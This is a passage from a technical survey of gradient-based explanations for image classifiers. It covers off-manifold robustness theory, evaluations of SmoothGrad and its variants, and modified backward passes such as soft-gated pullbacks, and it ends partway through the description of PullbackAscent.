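Two other methods give nearly the same result. Adding random noise of variance 0.1 to both pixels adds exactly 0.1·(w_1² + w_2²) to the expected squared error, so the best weights are again (0.91, 0). Adversarial training with a Euclidean radius of ε minimizes the square of |w_1 − 1| + ε·√(w_1² + w_2²), and for any ε below 1 the minimum is at (1, 0). None of these methods uses the manifold's location. They discourage slopes in all directions equally, and only the slopes that help fit the data remain.

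### Off-manifold robustness and the gradient

On a curved manifold, the directions in which an image can move slightly while staying on the surface form its tangent space. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent space at x. It splits any noise vector u into on-manifold noise, u_on = Pu, and off-manifold noise, u_off = u − Pu, which are at right angles to each other. Srinivas and colleagues measure relative off-manifold robustness by the ratio

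ρ_1 = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where f is one of the network's outputs and E is the average over random noise u. The ratio compares the output's response to the off-manifold part of the noise with its response to all of the noise. For the gradient, they define on-manifold alignment by

ρ_2 = ‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

which is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. Lower values are better for both ratios, and ρ_2 = 0 means that the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space.

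The two ratios are equal for Gaussian noise in the limit of small noise (Theorem 1). The proof uses the Taylor expansion f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·u for small u. If the noise has variance σ² in every pixel, the average of (∇f(x)·u)² is σ²‖∇f(x)‖². With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is σ²‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖². Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves ρ_2. In the two-pixel example, both ratios are 0.9 before the penalty and 0 after it.

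The theorem is nearly a restatement, but it is useful because it turns a question about how a picture looks into one about sensitivity, and because it holds for any differentiable network, however it was trained. For larger noise, the equality depends on how curved the manifold is, since a long step off a strongly curved surface may land on another part of it.

A gradient unrelated to the image has a ratio close to 1 rather than one half, because nearly all directions in pixel space are off-manifold. If the tangent space of a CIFAR-10 image has 128 of the 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has about 96 per cent (1 − 128/3,072) of its squared length off the manifold.

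### Signal and distractor

A gradient can lie on the data manifold without showing the object, because natural images also vary in their backgrounds. Replacing a lawn with gravel, for example, keeps a photograph on the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the pixels of each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the largest set of pixels whose values are statistically independent of the class, and the signal is the rest. If people photograph cats and dogs in the same places, the animal is the signal and its surroundings are the distractor.

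Theorem 2 concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which computes the exact probability of each class from the true distribution of images. When all classes are equally common, this probability is

p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σ_j p(x | j).

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σ_j p(j | x)·∇log p(x | j).

Each gradient on the right-hand side of the formula is the score for images of one class. The scores point along the data manifold, so any weighted sum of them does too. At the distractor pixels in the background, all classes have the same score, d. Since the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, the formula gives d − d = 0 there, so the gradient lies on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold.

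The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than the definition provides. Suppose that two pixels are each black or white at random, and that the class depends on whether they match. Each pixel alone is independent of the class, so the definition makes one of them a distractor. But the optimal classifier needs both, and its gradient is nonzero at both. The theorem holds if the background is independent of the class even when the object is known, which is plausible for images of cats and dogs in random places.

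The signal also includes anything that happens to predict the class. If the horses in a dataset usually stand under blue sky, the sky is part of the signal, and an optimal classifier's gradient will show it. Some datasets have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a large set of varied classes with different backgrounds, and ImageNet, with a thousand classes, may well be such a case. In such a dataset, the theorem doesn't exclude any pixels, so a correct gradient may highlight the whole picture.

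### Why robust training might lead there

Real networks aren't Bayes-optimal, so Srinivas and colleagues use two hypotheses to connect their theorems to practice. They suppose that people find a gradient readable exactly when it lies on the signal manifold, and that robust networks respond less to changes off that manifold than to changes on it.

Their main argument for the link to robustness generalizes the two-pixel example. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so a penalty on its size splits into

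‖∇f‖² = ‖P∇f‖² + ‖∇f − P∇f‖².

All training images lie on the manifold. Lowering the on-manifold term makes it harder for the network to tell them apart, whereas lowering the off-manifold term doesn't affect how any of them is classified. Training should therefore reduce the off-manifold term first, and accuracy should drop once the on-manifold term also starts to fall. This assumes the network can adjust the two terms separately. A linear model can, but a deep network uses the same weights for both, and Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation for it.

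Melamed and colleagues, whose theorem about untrained weights appeared in the first section, provide part of an explanation. For a network with one hidden layer and data in a flat subspace, they prove that a penalty on the weights multiplies the leftover random weights by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. The bound on the off-manifold gradient shrinks by the same factor. Smaller random starting weights also reduce the bound. In an experiment with a three-layer network, smaller starting weights made the network harder to attack with changes that leave the subspace, but hardly affected attacks within it. They leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

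High accuracy doesn't produce aligned gradients by itself. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) constructed a problem on which a maximum-margin classifier makes no errors, although its gradient is at right angles to the manifold for almost half of the images. They also tracked a network's gradient during ordinary training on handwritten digits. Its alignment with the manifold started at chance level, rose quickly in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. Ordinary training may therefore find readable directions early and then add slopes that obscure them.

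### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods: a penalty on the size of the gradient, Gaussian noise added to the training images (the training step of randomized smoothing), and adversarial training with PGD. They varied the strength of each method from almost nothing to far too much and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

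To estimate the tangent spaces, they trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into 128 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Small changes to these numbers move the reconstruction along the manifold, which gives 128 tangent directions at each image. They then perturbed images by equal-length steps in random directions on and off the manifold and measured how much the network's output changed.

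For readability, they compared the networks' logit gradients with the score estimated by a diffusion model, using LPIPS, the perceptual distance described in the previous section. The estimate is

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²,

where D(x, σ) is the diffusion model's denoised version of x and σ, the noise level, was 0.5. They picked this noise level because it gave the clearest pictures of the score, and they did so before comparing any gradients with it.

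With all three methods, the gradient's similarity to the score rose, peaked and then fell as training became more robust. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, but falling | High | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Still high | High | Highest |
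| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

On-manifold sensitivity and accuracy fell together, as expected from the argument about the two terms. The same happened with a fourth method, which penalizes the difference between the network's outputs for an image and a noisy copy. This is good evidence that adversarial attacks are not necessary, at least for small images.

The peak also makes methods harder to compare, because an experiment that tries a single penalty strength or noise level may test a method below or above its best setting. Aggarwal and colleagues' bird classifiers showed a similar peak, locating birds better with a small training radius than with a large one or with ordinary training.

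### How well the measurements support the account

Being more robust off the manifold than on it is a weak condition in this experiment, because there are 23 times as many off-manifold directions as tangent ones. If the experiment's equal-length steps have the same effect on and off the manifold, ρ_1 is about 0.96, the value for a random gradient. It falls to one half only if the squared effect of an on-manifold step is 23 times that of an off-manifold step.

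Bordt and colleagues measured the gradient's direction itself on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used it to generate new ones, which lie on a 10-dimensional surface in the 1,024-dimensional pixel space. On average, the logit gradient's projection onto the tangent space had 0.31 of the gradient's full length for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.10 for a random vector. These averages correspond to a ρ_2 of roughly 0.90 and 0.54, so even in the adversarially trained network, about half of the gradient's squared length was off the manifold. The theory explains the direction of the improvement, but real gradients are far from the ideal case in Theorem 2.

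Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare two explanations of the same digit. Participants found the explanation with the larger fraction of its length in the tangent space more structured in 315 of 600 comparisons and the other in 143, although the average fractions were close (0.38 and 0.32). This supports the link between the manifold and readability. But Bordt and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured and has nothing to do with the network.

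The two papers seem to disagree about ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. Srinivas and colleagues found that off-manifold steps had the larger effect, which means the gradient is less aligned with the manifold than a random direction would be. In Bordt and colleagues' user study, ordinary gradients had 0.27 of their length in the tangent space, slightly more than the 0.22 expected by chance. The results probably differ because Bordt and colleagues used logits, while Srinivas and colleagues define a network's outputs as probabilities. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) explains that successful training makes the loss nearly zero on all natural images, so the loss hardly changes along the manifold and any gradient must point off it. The same is true of probabilities that are close to 1 everywhere on the manifold, but not of logits, which can keep changing there.

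The score is an imperfect stand-in for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier. Srinivas and colleagues chose it because both lie on the data manifold and an optimal classifier isn't available. But the score of a photograph includes the background, which the optimal classifier's gradient leaves out according to Theorem 2. A gradient could therefore become more similar to the score by showing more of the background. On CIFAR-10 they also summed the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score of images in general. As the first section explained, adding the same function to every logit changes this sum without changing any prediction. They found the same pattern when they used only the predicted class's logit and a diffusion model that takes the class into account, but adding a function to every logit changes a single logit's gradient too. The curves are therefore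 stronger evidence that robust networks encode what images look like than that their classifications depend on it.

In a separate experiment, Srinivas and colleagues tested whether networks ignore distractors by placing the letter A above or below a handwritten digit and adding noise to only one of the two. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. They didn't run this test on networks trained with noise or a gradient penalty, so it is unclear whether these methods also make a network's gradients ignore the irrelevant parts of an image.

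On ImageNet, they measured only adversarially trained networks. For full-size photographs, they used existing ResNet-18s and estimated the score by shrinking each photograph to 64×64 pixels. Similarity to the score rose with robustness. They also trained excessively robust networks on 64×64 ImageNet, and for these both similarity and accuracy declined. Neither result shows that a penalty or noise would work as well on large photographs as on CIFAR-10.

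### Later and competing accounts

Later papers have used the account more than they have tested it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on it to justify using adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes that would alter a classifier's decision. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) offers it as a possible reason attackers can reconstruct private training images more easily from robust classifiers. In that study, the gradients that the attack follows generally had more recognizable structure in more robust networks.

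Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They consider datasets that are sparse relative to the model, meaning that the model can change its loss on any one training image without affecting its loss on the others. They prove that, if the size of the gradients and offsets at the training images is limited, the training loss is lowest when every logit gradient at a training image is a multiple of that image. They also prove that this classifier is as robust to small changes as the constraints allow. On this account, a robust network's gradient looks like the image because it is a scaled copy of it. The two-pixel example fits both theories, since (0.91, 0) lies on the manifold and is also a multiple of the training image (1, 0).

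Results from adversarially trained networks suggest that copying is at most part of the explanation for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues turned photographs into members of other classes by following the gradient. A copy of the photograph could not do this, because adding a multiple of an image to itself only makes it brighter or darker. In Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the gradient highlighted the digit but not the pattern next to it, which a copy would have included. Walker and colleagues' own experiments also support a limited role for copying. More data augmentation reduced the effect on handwritten digits, while larger networks showed more of it on CIFAR-10. Copying is therefore most likely when a large network learns from few images, and it would produce a gradient that is easy to read but doesn't show which parts of the image mattered.

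Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied images further from natural ones. They started from random noise and followed the gradient of a class's log probability until the network gave that class a probability above 0.9, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images occupied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images occupied about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those whose generated images occupied fewer dimensions were more robust. But even for the most robust networks, the dimension was far higher than for photographs. The generated images agreed with human perception only for the few classes where the dimension came closest to that of photographs.

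This seems to conflict with off-manifold robustness. Salvatore and colleagues' argument implies that confidence should fall as an image moves away from the manifold, but a classifier that ignores off-manifold changes altogether, like the one with weights (0.91, 0), gives (1, 100) the same answer as (1, 0) and stays equally confident however far an image moves in the unused direction. A network can satisfy both conditions if it ignores small off-manifold changes and loses confidence after large ones, but training that only flattens the function around photographs does nothing to encourage that loss of confidence. A network trained this way may have readable gradients at a photograph, yet following its gradients for many steps from a random image may still lead to noise.

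## Does averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad suffice?

SmoothGrad is only a partial substitute for adversarial training. It adds random noise to an image many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results. The average is usually easier to read than a single gradient. The method also works with any trained network without retraining it, whereas penalties, noisy training images and adversarial attacks all change the network. However, the average is the gradient of a different function from the one the network computes, and averaging can't remove gradient noise that is the same at every copy.

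### The algorithm

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed the following steps for an image x and a logit f. Draw n noise patterns z_1 to z_n, in which every pixel value comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Compute the logit gradient at each noisy copy x + z_k. Then average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + z_k).

The noise level is usually set as a percentage of the image's range of pixel values. Judging the maps by eye, Smilkov and colleagues recommended 10 to 20 per cent and saw little change beyond 50 samples.

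These settings are still common. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) mapped the parts of training images that had influenced a prediction. They smoothed the maps using 50 copies with 10 per cent noise to make them "more visually appealing".

### The function that SmoothGrad explains

Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + z) over all possible noise patterns z. Moving the image by a small δ moves every noisy copy by the same δ, so

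f_σ(x + δ) − f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z + δ) − f(x + z)] ≈ δ·E[∇f(x + z)].

The gradient of f_σ is therefore E[∇f(x + z)], which SmoothGrad approaches as the number of samples grows. ReLU kinks don't affect the argument, because a random copy almost never lands exactly on one.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, prove a more general version in which the Gaussian is only one possible kernel (a rule for how much weight each nearby image gets in the average). The kernel determines the gradient that the average converges to, and the distribution of the samples determines how fast it converges. They also construct four other kernels, each giving a different smoothing method.

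A function of one variable shows how much smoothing can change. Take

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.01 sin(100x),

a steady slope with a ripple on it. The ripple never moves the function by more than 0.01, but the derivative is 0.5 + cos(100x), which swings between −0.5 and 1.5. Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine by exp(−100²σ²/2). For σ = 0.03 this factor is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, so the smoothed derivative stays between 0.489 and 0.511. For σ = 0.01 the factor is 0.61, and most of the ripple survives.

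### Sampling error and bias

With a finite number of samples, SmoothGrad only estimates the smoothed gradient. In the ripple example with σ = 0.03, the derivatives at the noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 0.71. The error of their average is 0.71/√n, which is 0.10 for 50 samples and 0.05 for 200. Halving the error takes four times as much computation, which fits the observation that maps hardly improve beyond 50 samples.

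Averaging more samples does not reduce the difference between the smoothed gradient and the network's own gradient. At x = 0, the ripple function's derivative is 1.5, but its smoothed derivative is 0.51. With more samples, the estimate approaches 0.51 rather than 1.5. Only a lower noise level can close that gap, but it also brings the ripple back.

SmoothGrad's noisy copies of a photograph lie far from the original. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise of 0.15 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a Euclidean length of about 0.15·√150,528 ≈ 58. Nearly all the copies lie about that far from the photograph, while an attack that changes every value by 4/255 moves it by only about 6.

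Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same length, but it isn't harmless. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent is enough to carry images across the decision boundary and lowers classification accuracy significantly. The toy network from the first section behaves in the same way. At the image (0.6, 0.5), noise of 0.15 puts 32 per cent of the copies on the far side of the line x_1 = x_2, where the network no longer prefers class A. The smoothed gradient of A's logit is then

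0.68·(4, −3) + 0.32·(0, 1) ≈ (2.7, −1.7),

although the network's own gradient is either (4, −3) or (0, 1) everywhere.

Noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range. When σ is 0.15, a pixel at 0.9 exceeds 1 in about a quarter of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these invalid images as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps and puts the proportion of this noise as high as 12.6 per cent.

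### Which noise averaging removes

Averaging cancels only the parts of the gradient that vary between noisy copies, so it should work well when gradients jump at ReLU kinks. It should also help with max-pooling, because noise changes which position in a window has the largest value, and the average then spreads the gradient over several positions. Averaging doesn't remove the grid that a strided filter can produce, because that grid is the same for every image.

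SmoothGrad has a harder time removing slopes that training left in place. The linear model in the previous section started with weights (1, 3), even though its second pixel was useless. Its gradient is (1, 3) at every image, so SmoothGrad also gives (1, 3) at any noise level.

In a deep network, noise switches neurons on and off, so the leftover slopes do vary between copies. We can estimate how much this helps using the network with one hidden layer that Melamed and colleagues studied. Suppose half the neurons are active at the original image, and the noise is so strong that every neuron is active in half of the copies. A single gradient contains the sum of the leftover random weights of half the neurons, whereas the average contains half the sum for all the neurons. If the random weights are independent, averaging shortens the leftover part by only 29 per cent, however many samples are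 used.

### The retraining test

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested SmoothGrad with ROAR (remove and retrain), a forerunner of the DiffROAR test described earlier. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour and trained a new ResNet-50 on the altered images. If a map identifies the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than when random pixels are removed. They repeated each training run five times and also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest.

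Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the original network's drop was therefore due to the images being unlike its training data rather than to lost information.

The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy on Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). On unmodified images, accuracy was 66.7 per cent for Birdsnap and 84.5 per cent for Food-101. SmoothGrad and its variants used 15 noisy copies. If a map is good, accuracy should be low when its top 90 per cent is missing and high when only its top 10 per cent is left.

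| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

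In the removal test, SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient and much worse than chance. Hooker and colleagues conclude that it takes more computation than a single gradient without being more accurate. But SmoothGrad has the best results in the table when only the top 10 per cent of pixels remain. Together, these results mean that the highest-ranked tenth and the lowest-ranked tenth of pixels each contain nearly all the information about the class.

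The sign of the gradient probably explains this. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed values, which puts the most strongly negative derivatives at the bottom, though they may matter as much as the strongly positive ones. Ranking by absolute value would put both groups at the top. Taking absolute values moved a single gradient from worse than chance to slightly better than chance, but Hooker and colleagues don't list accuracies for SmoothGrad with absolute values. Their result is therefore weak evidence against SmoothGrad maps as people usually display them.

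The success of the two variants is more informative. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies. For each pixel's derivative g, the three methods are related by

E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g),

where E[g] is the SmoothGrad value. In the ripple example, the two terms on the right are about 0.25 and 0.5, so two thirds of the squared version comes from fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, which makes the squared version and VarGrad nearly the same map. If ROAR is a fair test, the size of the fluctuations at a pixel is a good guide to whether that pixel matters, and SmoothGrad discards it.

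But ROAR has its own biases. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so deleting scattered pixels does little harm, while deleting a solid region does a lot. The squared and variance maps tended to mark whole objects for deletion, while the other maps marked pixels spread more widely over the image, so some of the difference in their scores may reflect how concentrated each map is. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. A map that outlines a bird exactly could score badly because the bird-shaped hole it leaves reveals the class.

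SmoothGrad has also done poorly in tests without retraining. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared it with five methods that follow a path from a blank or blurred image to the real one. They used six ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and gave SmoothGrad 10 per cent noise and 50 samples. SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six, meaning that the network's confidence rose most slowly as they added the top-ranked pixels. On a ResNet-101 it scored 0.18, compared with 0.40 for integrated gradients. It was also worst or second worst when they removed pixels. Since they didn't include the plain gradient, their results don't show whether averaging helped or hurt. Adding and removing whole pixels also suits path methods better than gradients.

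### Adding noise to the weights

Bykov and colleagues suspected that strong noise works well because some of the noisy copies lie near the decision boundary, where the class probabilities change fastest. Their method, NoiseGrad, moves the boundary instead of the image. It multiplies every weight in the network by a random number close to 1 and averages the gradients of m such altered networks at the original image:

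NoiseGrad(x) = (1/m) Σ_k ∇f(x; w·η_k), with every entry of η_k drawn from N(1, σ_w²).

Bykov and colleagues raise the weight noise σ_w until the altered networks have lost about 5 per cent of the original's accuracy above chance. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image, each at half its usual level. They say ten samples of each kind are enough.

They tested these methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 photographs, so the background was unrelated to the class. The table gives averages over 256 images for a small residual network, using absolute values. Localization measures the extent to which the top-ranked pixels fall on the digit. Faithfulness is a correlation of the same kind as muFidelity, and sensitivity is the largest change in the map after a small change to the image.

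| Map | Localization | Faithfulness | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

SmoothGrad clearly improved localization, which supports the view that its poor ROAR result had to do with signs. None of the methods changed faithfulness much, and the differences are small compared with its standard deviation of about 0.15 across images. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad made the maps much more stable, but they explain an average over many altered networks that nobody uses. They also don't remove constant slopes, since multiplying the weights (1, 3) by random factors with a mean of 1 leaves them at (1, 3) on average.

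### Stability and fidelity

Two networks trained for the same task can have very different gradients. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied whether smoothing makes these gradients more alike. Their notion of stability concerns changes to the training data rather than to the image, unlike the one used so far. They define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed gradient, so an explanation that is faithful in the usual sense could have low fidelity if the plain gradient were itself a poor explanation.

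They prove an upper bound on each kind of error. The bound on instability falls as σ increases and approaches zero. The bound on the distance from the plain gradient is

Λ·σ·√m,

where m is the number of pixel values and Λ depends on the size of the network's weights. It grows in proportion to the noise. Upper bounds don't show what the actual errors do, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the measured errors moved in the same directions.

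Some of this gain in stability may be trivial, because heavy smoothing flattens a function and shrinks its gradient, and two maps that are both close to zero are close to each other. Comparisons that ignore overall brightness are more convincing. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50s on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 brightest pixels in each network's map of the same test image. With 15 per cent noise and 100 samples, smoothing raised the overlap (shared pixels divided by pixels in either set) from 0.061 to 0.122, or from about 57 shared pixels to about 109. Structural similarity rose from 0.163 to 0.227.

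Smoothing also increased the overlap between networks with different architectures, from 0.025 to 0.068 for a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer. But in all these comparisons, most of the brightest pixels in one smoothed map were still not among the brightest in the other.

Whether more agreement is desirable depends on the purpose. A researcher who uses a network to find out which parts of a medical scan indicate a disease wants a result that doesn't depend on the training run. Someone investigating why one network misclassified one image needs a result that preserves that network's peculiarities, and Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing in that case.

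### Does smoothing hide real sensitivities?

The fluctuations that SmoothGrad removes are real features of the network's gradient. If tiny changes in scattered pixels can alter the network's output, a map that leaves out those pixels makes the network look more robust than it is. Smilkov and colleagues concede that a noisy map may faithfully describe what the network does, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original faithfully.

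Smilkov and colleagues argue that the derivative fluctuates so sharply over small distances that its value at a single point means little. Its average over a neighbourhood would then better summarise how the network responds to a pixel.

Each position is right for a different size of change, as the ripple function shows. A step of 0.01 from x = 0 raises the function by 0.013, while the plain derivative of 1.5 predicts 0.015 and the smoothed derivative of 0.51 predicts 0.005. A step of 0.5 raises it by 0.247, while the plain derivative predicts 0.75 and the smoothed one predicts 0.256. The plain gradient better predicts the effect of changes much smaller than the noise, including most adversarial attacks. The smoothed gradient is probably better for changes large enough to see.

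A SmoothGrad map therefore has a definite meaning only given its noise level, which studies should report. This follows from Sarpong and Commey's broader argument that an explanation has meaning only relative to its assumptions, including which images count as nearby.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Bordt and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps and the gradients of adversarially trained networks were both better aligned with the data manifold, and so closer to natural images, than an ordinary network's plain gradients. SmoothGrad also passes the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues.

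Adversarial training makes the network's own gradient readable, and that gradient correctly predicts the effect of small changes to the input. SmoothGrad instead shows the gradient of an averaged function, while the network itself keeps its erratic gradients and remains as easy to attack as before. The averaged function may also be a worse classifier than the network, since an ordinary network makes more mistakes on noisy images. Training on noisy images reduces this problem, but SmoothGrad then requires retraining.

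Averaging probably doesn't remove feature leakage either. In BlockMNIST, for example, moderate noise doesn't turn the irrelevant pattern into a digit or move the real digit, so the gradients at most of the noisy copies should still highlight the pattern.

SmoothGrad's main advantage is that it needs no training and leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, but each map takes about 50 gradient computations instead of one. If it is combined with integrated gradients, 50 noisy copies with 200 steps each take 10,000 gradient computations.

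PGD-3 training needs six more network passes per image than ordinary training, and a 50-sample SmoothGrad map needs 98 more than a plain gradient. One epoch of PGD-3 training on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images therefore adds about as much computation as 78,000 SmoothGrad maps, and training takes many epochs. SmoothGrad requires far less computation to inspect a few thousand images. Adversarial training could require less only for a system that produces maps for millions of images.

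## Can changing only the backward pass suffice?

SmoothGrad averages many gradients of an unmodified network. A faster option is to run the network normally and change only the rules for propagating the output back to the pixels. The predictions stay the same, and one modified backward pass takes little more time than an ordinary one. On convolutional networks, this can give clear pictures of a class. It is less certain that the pictures show what the network uses, because guided backpropagation, an older method of this kind, also gave clear pictures, but they hardly depended on the network's weights.

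### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

For a ReLU with input z and an incoming signal r, the ordinary and guided backward rules are:

- ordinary: r if z > 0, otherwise 0
- guided: r if z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0

The guided rule's extra condition removes much of the information about the class. Suppose unit i in the first layer computes z_i = w_i·x for an image x and receives the backward signal r_i. The map is the sum of r_i·w_i over the active units, and its dot product with x is the sum of r_i·z_i. Both factors are positive in every term under the guided rule, so the map always points partly along x. With many random weight vectors, the map approaches a copy of the image, because random vectors that have a positive dot product with x average to a multiple of x. Under the ordinary rule, the signals have both signs, so these multiples of x largely cancel.

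Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which similarly concluded that guided backpropagation partly recovers its input. This would explain why its maps changed little in the weight-randomization check. The maps also barely changed when layers were randomized one at a time.

### The pullback

Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, proposed a different backward pass, which he later revised and tested more widely with Corizzo and Pietroń. It treats each layer as a matrix that depends on the input. A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, then by a diagonal matrix of gates, which are 1 for active units and 0 for the others. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives

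z(x) = W(x)·x + b(x),

where z is the list of logits and b(x) collects the effects of the biases. To explain one class, take the output direction u that is 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The pullback is

W(x)ᵀ·u,

which has one value for each pixel value. By the product rule, the gradient also has a term for how W(x) changes as x changes. The pullback omits it.

Using the gate in place of the derivative can change the sign of the result. The SiLU activation function is z·σ(z), where the gate is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = −2 the gate is 0.12, but the derivative is −0.09 because the function is decreasing there. The pullback therefore gives the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in z.

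A pullback also depends on how one writes the network. The product x_1·x_2 can be read as the matrix (x_2, 0) applied to x, or as (0, x_1) applied to x, but its gradient is always (x_2, x_1). An attention layer is a product of this kind, because it averages values computed from parts of the image, using weights that also depend on the image. Satkiewicz holds the weights fixed and sends the signal back only through the values, so within that layer, a patch that matters only because it directs attention to other patches gets no credit.

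In a ReLU network, the gates are constant within each linear piece, so the omitted term is zero and the pullback equals the noisy logit gradient. Satkiewicz therefore makes a second change for these networks.

### Soft gates

During the backward pass only, he replaces each ReLU's gate by Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the temperature τ is 0.6. The toy network from the first section has one ReLU, with input x_1 − x_2. At the image (0.6, 0.5), that input is 0.1 and the soft gate is Φ(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.57. The soft pullback of A's logit is

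0.57·(4, −4) + (0, 1) ≈ (2.3, −1.3).

At (0.4, 0.5), on the other side of the border, the gate is 0.43 and the soft pullback is about (1.7, −0.7). The gradient jumps from (4, −3) to (0, 1) between the same two points.

For a single layer, this is SmoothGrad without the sampling. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel gives z a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, so the unit is active in a fraction Φ(z/(σ‖w‖)) of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.15, this fraction is 0.68, as in the previous section. A temperature of 0.6 corresponds to a σ of about 0.42.

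In deeper networks, the two methods differ because soft gates use the activations of the clean image rather than those of noisy copies. But the soft pullback of a deep network is generally not the gradient of any function, even an averaged one, so it does not exactly predict small changes in any function.

Soft gates also change which paths through the network get the most weight. For example, three paths might each pass through three ReLUs, the first with inputs of 1.2 at all three, the second with 0.06 at all three, and the third with 1.2, 1.2 and −0.06. Hard gates give these paths weights of 1, 1 and 0, while soft gates give them 0.93, 0.16 and 0.44. Soft gates therefore favour strongly active paths and partly restore a path that hard gates cut off because of one slightly negative input. Satkiewicz suspects that the strongly active paths are mostly fixed early in training and carry an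 important part of the computation, but he leaves this for future work.

The modified backward pass treats max-pooling similarly. It divides the signal among the values z in a window in proportion to exp(z/0.3), instead of sending all of it to the largest. For values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the shares are 55, 39, 4 and 2 per cent.

### PullbackAscent

The iterated version, PullbackAscent, repeatedly moves the image along its soft pullback v:

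x_(t+1) = x_t + α·v(x_t)/‖v(x_t)‖.

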